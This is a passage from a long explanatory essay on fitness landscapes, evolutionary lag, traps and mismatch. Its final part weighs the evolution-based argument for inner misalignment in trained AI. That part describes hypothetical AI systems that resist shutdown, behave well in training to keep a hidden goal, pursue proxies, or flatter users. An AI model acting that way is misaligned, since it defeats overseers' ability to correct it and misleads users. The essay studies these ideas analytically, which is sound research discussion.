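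The first is missing data. Eight letters allow 65,536 variants, but the researchers had reliable measurements for only 27% of them for TetR and for between 49% and 66% for the other three proteins. A variant counts as a peak if it beats its measured neighbours, even if a missing one is better. On a complete landscape with random values, 4% of variants would be peaks, compared with 12% on the TetR landscape. The researchers argue that the gaps did little to distort the landscape, because strong and weak variants were about equally likely to be missing. But gaps can still create false peaks, and a simulated walk stops at those too.

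The results also depend on the threshold for success, which is the score of the natural site. On a scale where the strongest variant scores 1, the natural site used for Fis scores 0.97 and the one for IHF 0.95, so a walk that ended at 0.94 would count as a failure on either landscape. The experiments measured regulation, not fitness. Bacteria may do better with moderate regulation if, for example, very tight binding makes a gene slow to switch on when they need it.

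### When many genotypes produce the same trait

Many mutations don't change an organism's traits. For example, an RNA molecule folds into a shape that affects what it does, and a great many sequences fold into the same shape. If fitness depends only on the shape, a population can move through these sequences without losing fitness. As its sequences change, mutations can produce shapes that they couldn't have produced before.

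In *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) studied nine maps from genotypes to traits, most of them models of how RNA and proteins fold or assemble, and gave each trait a random fitness. A connected set of genotypes that share a trait is then a peak with probability 1/(*ε* + 1), where *ε* is the number of other traits one mutation away from the set. With one such trait the probability is 1/2, and with 99 it is 1/100. If fitness is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average fitness of a peak is 0.67 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Large sets tend to border on more traits, so they are rarely peaks, but those that are peaks tend to be high. Simulated walks ended at high peaks more often than they would have if every peak were equally likely to be reached. But on the maps where each set bordered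 on few other traits, there was seldom an uphill path to the highest peak.

In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) computed the shapes of all of the nearly 17 million 12-letter RNA sequences. They gave the shapes random fitness values and simulated evolution. Under the pairing rules of natural RNA, more than 80% of populations found the highest peak. This is a stricter test than finding one of several high peaks.

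These results come from random fitness values, so they show only the effect of the map's structure. Other maps are much less favourable. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues describe simulations with biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer to illustrate evolution. About 68% of the walks ended on a local peak, and the rest were still moving among equally fit genotypes after a million steps.

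### Other ways out

Besides drift and tunnelling, a population might get off a peak through a longer route, recombination or a change in the environment.

Longer routes, like the one above that used a third mutation, become more numerous as the number of possible mutations grows. Biologists call them extra-dimensional bypasses. They made little difference on the DHFR landscape because it already had plenty of short uphill paths. A larger landscape can also have more uphill paths that lead to lower peaks. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues report that, on one family of model landscapes, adding more possible versions of each gene increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak but lowered the share of uphill paths that ended there.

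Recombination usually makes it harder to escape from a local peak. Suppose that a rare organism has two mutations that are helpful together, on different chromosomes, and mates with an ordinary member of a haploid population. Only a quarter of their offspring inherit both mutations. If each pair of parents has two surviving offspring, the number of organisms with the combination roughly halves every generation, and a 5% advantage cannot make up for that. Recombination does less damage if the two genes are close together on a chromosome, because offspring then tend to inherit them together. In one simulation, recombination helped populations to escape from local peaks when the landscape kept changing.

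A changing environment can turn a valley into a slope. Suppose the climate in Elster's second case changes temporarily, making B fitter than both A and C. The population moves to B. When the old climate returns, A and C are both uphill from B, and if the two mutations are equally common, a large population has about a 77% chance of moving to C. Elster discusses a similar possibility, in which a structure proves useful for something it did not evolve for, but he calls it a chance phenomenon and not a general mechanism. A different change could just as easily have moved the population away from a good peak. Such changes are common, at least for microbes. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reports that peaks shift with temperature and drug concentration.

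### How common trapping is

On the five measured landscapes, between about 24% and 90% of simulated walks stopped below the researchers' threshold for a high peak, so stopping short is common, as Wright feared. But the walks reached high peaks between 1.6 and 7 times as often as they would have if each had ended at a peak chosen at random.

Li and colleagues suggest that having many peaks may make evolution less predictable without trapping it. This fits the DHFR landscape better than the regulatory landscapes, because DHFR walks from the same starting point reached many different high peaks. A population can also fail to reach any peak. Some populations never settle, such as those that cycle through three types as in rock-paper-scissors. Others may have a single peak to climb, but an extremely long path to it. Computer scientists have constructed landscapes of this kind, but nobody knows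 whether they exist in nature.

All these measurements cover at most nine letters of DNA. A whole genome has far more possible routes off a local peak, but a mutation that affects how a body develops may also disturb many organs at once. Li and colleagues think the landscapes of developmental genes could be highly constrained and call for more evidence. Yudkowsky's suggestion that a local peak kept selection from building a brain that pursues fitness is therefore possible, but no experiment comes close to testing it.

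A stuck population has lower fitness than it could have, but this doesn't imply that its goals are different. Bacteria with a poor version of DHFR grow slowly in trimethoprim, but they don't pursue anything different from bacteria with a good one. In neural networks too, scoring poorly on the training objective is a different problem from learning a goal that departs from it, whether or not training gets stuck in a similar way.

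## How adaptations fall behind a changing environment

A population can fall short of the best design because its environment changes faster than selection can follow. The resulting gap between its present traits and those that would be best now is called evolutionary lag. For example, if springs get warmer every year, the best date for a bird to lay its eggs gets earlier every year. Selection may make the birds lay earlier in every generation and still leave them laying too late. If the environment stopped changing, a lagging population would catch up, unlike one stuck on a local peak.

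### The moving-optimum model

The usual model of lag uses a trait that varies continuously, such as laying date. In one generation of selection,

change in mean trait = *G* × selection gradient

*G* is the additive genetic variance of the trait, whereas Fisher's theorem uses the additive genetic variance of fitness. The selection gradient is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the mean trait. The mean trait therefore moves uphill in proportion to this slope, much as a parameter moves downhill in gradient descent, but it doesn't move if *G* is zero.

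Suppose that fitness follows a bell-shaped curve around the best trait value, or optimum. If the population's mean trait is a distance *L* from the optimum, the logarithm of its mean fitness is *L*²/(2*V*) lower than it would be at the optimum. A larger *V* means a wider bell and weaker selection, so organisms lose less fitness by being slightly off. The slope of log mean fitness at distance *L* is *L*/*V*, so the mean trait moves *GL*/*V* towards the optimum in each generation, where *G* is the trait's additive genetic variance.

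Now let the optimum move by *k* per generation, starting from a perfectly adapted population. At first the slope is zero and the population barely responds, so the lag grows. As it grows, the slope gets steeper and the response gets faster. The lag stops growing when the population moves as fast as the optimum, which happens when *GL*/*V* = *k*. The steady lag is therefore

*L* = *k* × *V* / *G*

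In this example, *V* = 20 and *G* = 0.5, and the trait is measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much individuals typically differ. If the optimum moves by 0.01 per generation, the lag settles at 0.4 and mean fitness is only 0.4% below its maximum. If the optimum moves by 0.1 per generation, the lag settles at 4 and mean fitness is about a third below its maximum. The table shows the population over time in the faster case.

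| Generation | Lag | Movement per generation | Mean fitness (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.022 | 98% |
| 50 | 2.87 | 0.072 | 81% |
| 100 | 3.68 | 0.092 | 71% |
| 200 | 3.97 | 0.099 | 67% |

By generation 200 the population is evolving almost five times as fast as in generation 10, but it is much worse adapted. The optimum is now four standard deviations from the population's average, so nearly all its members fall short of it.

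A population survives only if its members still leave enough offspring while they lag behind the optimum. Suppose each organism at the optimum would leave 1.5 surviving offspring on average, where 1 keeps the population stable. If the lag reduces that number by a third, the average falls to 1, and if the environment changed any faster, the population would shrink until it died out. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models of this kind and concludes that populations can rarely sustain a change of more than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, though it calls the figure a rule of thumb. Populations can evolve faster for a short time, but with many deaths. During one drought, the average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died.

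The formula also implies that weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection. If *V* is 40 instead of 20, the lag doubles to 8 and mean fitness drops to 45% of its maximum. If *V* is 5, the lag is 1 and mean fitness stays at 90%. When selection is weak, the population has to fall further behind the optimum before selection is strong enough for it to keep pace. Very strong selection also does harm, because it lowers the fitness of individuals that differ from the mean by ordinary amounts. The result also depends on sexual reproduction. In the asexual model of *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022), the loss of fitness from lag hardly depends on the strength of selection.

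Treating *G* as a constant is a simplification too. A moving optimum makes some rare alleles more common, and Kopp and Matuszewski report that this can increase *G* up to fourfold in large populations. Even a doubling would halve the lag in the faster case and reduce the loss of fitness from a third to about a tenth. But the increase takes time, and it is small in small populations. A moving optimum can also disturb traits whose optimum has not moved. If the genes that make birds lay earlier also make them smaller, selection for early laying will reduce body size below its optimum until selection for larger size is strong enough to stop the decline.

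A population survives only if its members have enough offspring, but selection depends on how those members compare with one another. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) models an asexual population that has fallen so far behind its changing environment that no member has the best trait any more. The fittest organisms keep the same advantage over the average while the whole population's fitness declines, so a biologist who measured only relative fitness would miss the decline.

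### Lag in wild birds

Great tits feed their young on caterpillars, which are briefly abundant in spring. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study of a Dutch population in which the birds lay earlier in warm springs, but not early enough to match the timing of the caterpillars. The study predicted that even mild climate change would shift the best laying date at close to the fastest rate the population could sustain.

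The birds' ability to adjust to a warm spring is an example of plasticity, in which the same genotype produces different traits in different conditions. Plasticity reduces how far selection has to shift the trait. If the optimum moves by 0.1 per generation and plasticity accounts for 0.06 of that, selection has to produce only the remaining 0.04. With the values above, the lag is then 1.6 instead of 4, and mean fitness falls by 6% instead of a third.

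Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, looked for lag in 71 long-term datasets on 17 species, nearly all of them birds. Breeding and other seasonal events came earlier as temperatures rose, but on average selection still favoured individuals that were earlier than the rest. The strength of this selection showed no trend over the years, as we would expect if the animals stayed a constant distance behind a moving optimum.

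The size of the lag is much less certain than its direction. The lag is the selection gradient multiplied by *V*. The average gradient was about 0.16, so the average lag would be 3.2 standard deviations if *V* were 20, but only 0.8 if *V* were 5. The team had no measurements of *V* for the species in their data, so they used values from other species. With large values of *V*, 9 of 13 species were too far behind to persist in the long run.

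### Evolutionary traps

Lag in the moving-optimum model builds up gradually, but an evolutionary trap can harm a well-adapted population at once. Many animals rely on cues to make choices. A fruit fly, for example, heads for the dark to find humid places. An evolutionary trap occurs when a cue that was once reliable leads an organism to a choice that harms its fitness. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (Pelletier and Coltman, 2018) gives the example of Australian snakes and lizards, which declined steeply after people introduced the cane toad. The toad looked like food to them, but it is highly toxic.

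The best-known evolutionary trap involves an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, whose males try to mate with short brown beer bottles. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts how the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz tested this after finding males on discarded bottles. They set out four bottles on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed them, and one beetle stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

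Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottle was a supernormal stimulus, an object that presents a cue more strongly than anything in nature. To a male beetle, it may have looked like a very large, very shiny female. Because they had only four bottles and no other objects for comparison, Gwynne and Rentz could not tell which feature of the bottle attracted the males.

An experiment on a related species supports the idea that shininess attracts male beetles. Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, hung pairs of blue traps, one glossy and one matte, near flowering eucalyptus trees. In sunshine, a glossy trap had a 51% chance of catching at least one male, compared with 14% for a matte trap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total catches in sunshine were similar, at 62 beetles in glossy traps and 54 in matte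 ones. Under cloud, gloss made no clear difference. The team also stuck painted model beetles to the trees, and the glossy models attracted about twice as many visitors as the matte ones.

Neither experiment measured the effect on reproduction. Scientific American's *Ignobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* points out that nobody had studied whether the bottles harmed the beetle population. A male that spends a morning on a bottle presumably loses chances to mate, but the population may be barely affected if other males fertilise the females.

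Other traps work in a similar way. Floating plastic can resemble prey in colour, shape and movement, and *Comparative cognition for conservationists* reports that seabirds, turtles and fish die from eating it. Some aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how these insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings that polarise light more strongly than a stream does, and the eggs die.

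A cue can also mislead an animal about timing. Lake sturgeon, a long-lived North American fish, spawn when rivers warm in spring, the earliest around a new moon. In cold water their young take about 30 days to start drifting downstream, so they set out near the next new moon, when predators can't see well. Warmer water speeds up their development. In one study, larvae at 18.3°C were ready 13.5 days sooner than larvae at 15.4°C. That is almost half a lunar cycle, so the faster larvae could end up drifting under a full moon.

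Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, tested how much such conditions matter. They took eggs from eight pairs of sturgeon and raised half of each family at 10°C and half at 18°C. The warm-raised larvae were smaller, averaging 19.1 mm compared with 21.9 mm. They then released larvae into an artificial stream with two rock bass and counted the survivors after an hour. The stream was either dark or lit by simulated moonlight, and it held either many or few other prey animals. They ran 64 trials, one for each combination of conditions in each family.

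Rearing temperature, moonlight and the amount of other prey all affected survival. With plenty of other prey, the team's statistical model gives a survival rate of about 69% for cold-raised larvae in the dark and 19% for warm-raised larvae in moonlight. With few other prey, the rate for warm-raised larvae in moonlight is about 6%.

These results show that the wrong combination of conditions is deadly for larvae, but not that the adults are already in a trap. To show that, researchers would need to find that adults following the temperature cue leave fewer surviving young than adults that spawn at other times.

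### Four types of mismatch

Traps are examples of what biologists call evolutionary mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that makes a trait worse at producing the effect for which selection favoured it, or stops it from producing that effect at all. "Teleofunctional" refers to defining a trait's function by its history. Cofnas distinguishes four types of mismatch.

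| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underdevelopment | The trait doesn't develop properly | Thalidomide in the womb stunts a child's arms |
| Ineffectiveness | The trait develops but no longer works | Pale moths stand out on trees after pollution kills the pale lichen |
| Misrepresentation | The organism gets the world wrong | A jackdaw reared by a person courts humans |
| Misresponse | The organism gets the world right, but its response no longer serves its purpose | A cat shut in with a supply of live mice goes on killing after it has stopped eating |

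Only misrepresentation involves something like a false belief, as when the male beetle treats a bottle as a female or the seabird treats plastic as food. The cat recognises the mice correctly. Because most hunts in the wild fail, cats evolved a stronger drive to stalk and pounce than to eat, so when every hunt succeeds, they keep hunting after they are no longer hungry.

The taste for sweetness can fail through misrepresentation or misresponse. An artificial sweetener causes misrepresentation, because the tongue signals sugar where there is none. Eating too much real sugar is misresponse, because the tongue detects the sugar correctly but the person's response to it has become harmful. Better information would not necessarily help, since ice cream tastes just as good to people who know what is in it. People who use contraception likewise know what it does. Many proxy goals produce misresponse,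 because a creature can want something even when it knows exactly what that thing is.

The line between the two types is harder to draw in simple organisms. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the pull leads down to the oxygen-poor water they need, but in the southern hemisphere it would lead the same bacteria up towards the surface. Arguably, a bacterium moved south registers magnetic north correctly but responds badly. Cofnas calls this misrepresentation because, on the theory he uses, an internal state represents whatever has to be true for the response to work, so the pull represents the direction of oxygen-poor water. But by the same reasoning, sweetness might represent food that is worth eating, and overeating sugar would be misrepresentation too.

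Cofnas's definition doesn't require a mismatch to be harmful. For example, mice have evolved ways to escape from cats. These are useless where there are no cats, but the mice are better off there. Other writers use "mismatch" only for cases in which fitness falls.

### When a trap corrects itself

A trap creates selection against the behaviour that leads animals into it. Selection can correct the behaviour if some animals already respond differently, their offspring inherit the difference, and the population lasts long enough.

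Suppose that 1% of a population of 10,000 animals ignore a misleading cue and that offspring inherit the response of a single parent. Animals that follow the cue leave 0.8 surviving offspring on average, and those that ignore it leave 1.2. The population shrinks to about 1,570 after 12 generations and then recovers, because by then most of its members ignore the cue. If followers leave only 0.2 offspring, selection works faster and the population reaches its low point after four generations, but only about 220 animals are left. A population that started with 100 animals would fall to about two and could easily die out by chance.

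Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population recovers by adapting. Pelletier and Coltman report that this takes about 25 generations in large laboratory populations of yeast. They also describe a failed case in the Glanville fritillary, a European butterfly. As people broke up its habitat, selection favoured butterflies that were good at colonising new patches, but local populations still died out. Rescue is harder when the environment keeps changing. A population can shrink and then recover after a single shock, but if the optimal traits keep changing, a population that has started to shrink gets no chance to catch up.

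Sometimes selection has little or no effect on the behaviour. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice between cucumber and tomato plants. After ten generations the mites still preferred cucumber, although it had become the worse choice.

Learning can be much faster than selection because it works within a lifetime. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond. A snake killed by its first cane toad, for example, can't learn to avoid them. Learning can also lead an animal into a trap. Young jackdaws learn what a mate looks like from whoever raises them, and they can't change what they learned later.

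### Testing a mismatch claim

The main criticism of mismatch explanations is that they are easy to invent, because almost any unwelcome trait can be blamed on some difference between modern life and the past. Cofnas quotes a critic who complains that one could call the same thing both familiar and novel. Vegetarianism, for example, seems novel because our ancestors ate meat, but familiar as a food taboo, which all human societies have.

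*Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) compares two rival mismatch explanations for type 2 diabetes. The first is that people carry genes suited to the scarcer food of the past. The second is that a fetus whose mother is poorly nourished develops a body suited to scarcity and then grows up with plenty of food. Both would explain why diabetes becomes common when food becomes plentiful. Researchers could test between them by comparing people who have similar genes and adult diets but were nourished differently before birth. Only the second explanation predicts that this difference in nourishment would affect their risk of diabetes.

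Griffiths and Bourrat say a claim of mismatch must specify a trait, the organism's current environment, a reference environment in which the trait does better, and a measure of doing better, usually fitness. The reference environment is the hardest to specify. Evolutionary psychologists often appeal to an "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", but a species lives in many environments while a trait evolves, and changes those environments itself. A claim of mismatch is safest when some condition stayed much the same for a very long time and records show that it then changed, as when large gut parasites almost disappeared from rich countries.

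A good test of a trap also has to separate the cue from the outcome it used to predict, as Franklin and colleagues did by varying gloss alone, and show that animals which follow the cue have lower fitness than they would if they made another available choice. A few mistakes are not enough to show this, because no cue is perfect, even in the environment where the response evolved. For example, water fleas grow armour when they detect chemicals from predators, but some end up in ponds without predators, where the armour lowers their fitness. To test for a trap in the bottle beetles, researchers could scatter stubbies over some plots and clear them from others, then count how many females in each produce fertile eggs.

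## The argument from evolution to the goals of trained systems

AI researchers call a mismatch between a trained system's goal and its training objective inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the objective itself fails to capture what the developers want. Some researchers cite human evolution as a reason to expect inner misalignment in AI systems.

### From illustration to warning

AI researchers who discussed humans and evolution used to call trained optimisers "optimisation daemons". Hubinger and colleagues dropped the name in 2019 because it made the systems sound human, but they kept evolution as an illustration. On their account, evolution is an optimiser that built human brains, which are themselves optimisers with their own objectives. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy to live up to "intense scrutiny" and offer it as an aid to explanation and, "to some extent,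 an existence proof". They base their concerns about AI on separate arguments about how training works.

*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, relies much more on the analogy. Soares expects that an AI system will eventually become good at things far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that whatever made it behave well in training will not carry over. He bases this on human history. Humans can reason about fitness, which their ape ancestors couldn't do, but they still eat for pleasure and have invented condoms.

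Soares's explanation is that a system learns the same lessons about how to reason from many different tasks, much as people learn the same arithmetic from counting apples or coins. A system trained on enough tasks will therefore reason well whatever its goal is. But the goal is a "free parameter", and nothing equally strong pushes it towards what the developers want. He imagines a company that trains a system to pursue objectives described in English, let its operators remove it from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The training works until the system becomes far more capable and starts to resist being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying in operation.

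Soares acknowledges that this prediction is hard to test in advance, because he expects weaker systems to behave well whether or not he is right about stronger ones. Others argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is about how hard goals are to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's examples include the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Nobody could have foreseen either from the rules of natural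 selection alone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises the point as a claim that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it.

Not all of Yudkowsky and Soares's AI examples fit the analogy. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, they write that chatbots are learning to do whatever makes people press a thumbs-up button, rather than what is good for those people. If training rewarded thumbs-ups, this would be outer misalignment, because the chatbot would be pursuing the criterion it was selected by, like a person who cares only about fitness. They also suggest that chatbots have acquired a basic impulse to flatter, which operates even when the user is at risk of psychosis. This example fits the analogy better because such an impulse is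 closer to the taste for sugar.

### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured fitness.
2. Humans, whom natural selection produced, do not aim at fitness.
3. Therefore, selection can produce capable agents with goals other than its criterion.
4. Training an AI system is similar to natural selection in the relevant ways.
5. Therefore, trained systems will have goals other than their training objectives.

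Critics dispute both the premise about humans and the premise about similarity. Quintin Pope rejects the similarity premise in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* The critical essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives a shorter version of the argument, which treats evolution as a loss function (a training objective that measures error). According to this version, humans do not want to minimise evolution's loss, so AIs will not want to minimise theirs.

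Even if all the premises of both versions are true, they don't support conclusions this strong. The human case shows that selection for fitness can produce an agent with a different goal. If training is similar, it can also produce an agent with a goal other than the one it was trained for. To show that it will, we would have to know how often such processes have this result, and humans are only one case. Other species don't add to the evidence, because an animal that can't represent fitness could not have aimed at it under any kind of selection.

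### Possible, likely or disastrous

People use the argument to support three conclusions: that trained systems can end up with goals other than their training objectives, that they probably will, and that this would be a disaster. Support for one is easily mistaken for support for another. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepts a weaker form of the argument and notes that people often confuse it with a stronger one.

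Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only to show that the mismatch is possible. They separately argue that if many goals fit the training data equally well, most trained optimisers with high scores will have the wrong goal, because there are more wrong goals than right ones. That argument relies on the number of goals without showing how probable each one is. For example, 999 wrong goals and one right goal might fit the data. If training were 2,000 times as likely to produce the right goal as any particular wrong one, the system would have a two-thirds chance of getting the right goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour simple goals, and they think this will usually make the right goal less likely, because some of the many wrong goals will probably be simpler.

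Soares argues that a mismatch is likely and that alignment will fail to generalise "by default". He and Yudkowsky argue that the result would be disastrous. In their book, human extinction is a side effect of an AI system pursuing something that seems pointless to us. They compare this to people who, without any ill will, destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land.

An odd goal is not enough to cause a disaster. Someone who prefers sucralose to sugar has departed from what selection favoured, but this does little harm. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that the book leaves open how hard it is to align AI systems, whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The evolution analogy bears mostly on the first question, and little on whether, for example, better security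 at AI companies and biology labs would stop a misaligned system. Soares grants that people, who can foresee the problem and change how they train, have a better chance than natural selection did.

### Four causes of a mismatch

The human case could have several causes, and they have different implications for AI:

- **Stuck search:** Selection reached a local peak and could not get from there to a creature that pursued fitness.
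- **Moved environment:** What people want used to serve fitness well, but conditions have changed.
- **Tied goals:** Several goals led to equally high fitness, so selection could not choose between them.
- **Constrained design:** A proxy worked best, given the limits on what a brain could know and compute.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* appeals to all four within a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky and Soares write that genes could more easily attach pleasure to sweetness than to the concept of nutrition, which suggests a stuck search. They add that pursuing fitness takes a very sophisticated brain (a constrained design), that AI training data does not distinguish being helpful from seeming helpful (tied goals), and that new technology has made the tastiest food unhealthy (a moved environment).

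A variant of the red-door maze described earlier shows that two goals can score equally well even when the search is not stuck. An agent earns one point for reaching the exit of a maze. In 1,000 training mazes, the exit is always green and nothing else is. One version of the agent has learned to seek exits and another has learned to seek green things. Both score 1,000, the maximum possible, so neither is stuck at a local peak below a higher one. A better search algorithm or a million more mazes of the same kind would not favour one over the other.

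Both agents then face 100 new mazes, half of which have a grey exit and a green box. The agent that seeks exits scores 100. The agent that seeks green things still navigates as well as before, but it scores 50 because it goes straight to the box in the mazes that have one.

Developers can break the tie by changing the training. If ten of the original 1,000 mazes had had a grey exit and a green box, the second agent would have scored only 990. But developers have to find situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that deliberately searching for them becomes exponentially harder as the objective becomes more complex. If we write each objective as a string of bits, about a million objectives are shorter than one of 20 bits, and about a trillion are shorter than one of 40 bits. However, a single situation can rule out many of these alternatives.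 A grey exit lowers the score of every agent whose goal requires something green, so developers may need far fewer situations than these numbers suggest.

Two goals can produce the same behaviour even when the agent has enough information to tell them apart. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp comes on. The delay lets the agent tell that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is light will both press it as often as they can, so training based only on behaviour can't distinguish them.

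Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a similar result about honesty. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about the measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. One possible system says what it believes, while another says whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements in training are always correct, both systems get full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training would produce the other one, so it supports the claim that a mismatch can happen, but not that it is likely.

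Moving agents to a new environment causes a different kind of failure. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of these actions, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. In a test environment that always rewards the task, the best policy is always to choose the task. If the agents keep this policy in an environment that rewards conduct 20% of the time, no copy reproduces the first time conduct is rewarded, and the line dies out. It has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations (0.8¹⁰).

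Seeking green and seeking exits both earned a perfect score in training. The agent learned to seek green and failed when the environment changed, whereas an agent that sought exits would have kept its perfect score. In Brennan and colleagues' model, by contrast, the policy that later fails was the only one that did best in the old environment.

AI systems can also end up with a constrained design, because proxies save computation in them as they do in animals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalising a system for long computations might make it less likely to become an optimiser, but would make any optimiser that did emerge more likely to pursue proxies.

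The four causes predict different scores in training and different behaviour afterwards.

| Cause | Score in training | Behaviour afterwards | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck search | Below the best available | Mediocre even in familiar conditions | A search that can cross valleys |
| Moved environment | As high as possible | Good until conditions change, then worse for any system tuned to the old ones | Training in the new conditions |
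| Tied goals | As high as possible | Depends on which goal the system learned | Training situations where the goals lead to different actions |
| Constrained design | As high as the system's limits allow | Good until the proxy and the objective come apart | Looser limits, followed by more training |

A perfect training score means that the search for parameters did not get stuck at a lower score. If the system later fails, developers could repeat the training from different random starting parameters. If some runs produce agents that seek exits and others produce agents that seek green things, the two goals scored equally well in training. Even if every run produces an agent that seeks green things, the goals may have scored equally well, because the network may learn colours more easily than exits.

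Explanations differ on why people evolved tastes instead of a desire for fitness. Yudkowsky mainly argues that evolution's search got stuck, while Samuelson and Swinkels describe tastes as a design made under constraints. Rayo and Robson come close to describing a tie, because in their model an agent born with all the inherited information would have done no better than one with tastes. A change in environment explains why a taste for sugar now does harm, but not why people had that taste instead of a desire for fitness.

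### How a working proxy can block its replacement

A stuck search can preserve a proxy that already works well, because replacing the proxy would improve little, although being stuck is not itself a mismatch of goals.

Hubinger and colleagues expect some systems to become good at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to adopt the objective later. They argue that the benefit of changing one part of a network depends on what the other parts currently do, and that pursuing the objective may take more parts. An agent needs to know how its actions affect a proxy to pursue it, but may also need to know how the proxy affects the objective to pursue the objective itself.

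Whether they do may depend on the steps in between. Suppose that an agent with a proxy goal scores 95, and that it could score 99 if it had both the objective as its goal and the knowledge of how to achieve it. With these invented numbers, neither change helps alone:

- proxy goal, without the extra knowledge: 95
- proxy goal, with the extra knowledge: 94, because the knowledge takes up capacity and has no use yet
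- objective as the goal, without the knowledge: 60, because the agent has to guess what works
- objective as the goal, with the knowledge: 99

The agent is at a local peak. If it had started with no goal and a score of 20, adopting the objective would have raised its score to 60, and acquiring the knowledge would then have raised it to 99. But with the proxy it already scores 95, so adopting the objective first would lower its score to 60. A real network has many parameters, so gradient descent may find a path that avoids this drop.

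A proxy can also persist without a valley. If only one training maze in 10,000 has a grey exit and a green box, an agent that seeks green things loses 0.01% of its possible reward, and only that maze could provide a training signal to change its goal. Even there, an agent that always goes to the box never reaches the exit, so it never earns the reward that would reinforce going to the exit. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found something similar in real maze agents, whose early learned values persisted and could inhibit new ones.

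Hubinger and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which training puts almost no pressure on a system's goal. The system's goal is to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will make five attempts, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training gives it the goal of reaching A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three attempts. A system that understood this would behave perfectly in training. Its real goal would then no longer affect its score, so training would do little to alter it, and the goal could "crystallise". This requires a system that knows it is in training and cares about what happens afterwards, which is much more than a green-seeking maze agent needs.

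### What the human case adds

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, accepts that several goals may fit the same training, and that developers then can't assume they will get the one they want. But he argues that for anyone who already accepts this, the fact that people care about things other than their genes is no further reason for concern.

Garfinkel adds that he would probably be more worried about AI if people cared only about spreading their genes. If so, the fact that they don't should make him slightly less worried. The probability of an outcome must lie between the values it would take after each possible finding, so if one finding would raise it, the opposite finding must lower it.

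He also finds some reassurance in how people feel about killing. Our ancestors sometimes gained by killing and often suffered for it, and most people today have a strong aversion to murder. The aversion varies between people, gives way when the incentives are strong enough, and seems weaker for methods our ancestors did not have, such as drone strikes. Still, it carries over to modern conditions better than the taste for sugar does. An argument based only on sugar and contraception leaves out cases like this.

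One reply to Garfinkel is that a mismatch has actually happened in humans. Selection for fitness produced highly capable agents that mostly pursue other things. This is a counterexample to the view that, although many goals fit the same training, the process will settle on the simplest one, which is assumed to be the selection criterion itself. Hubinger and colleagues mean roughly this by an existence proof.

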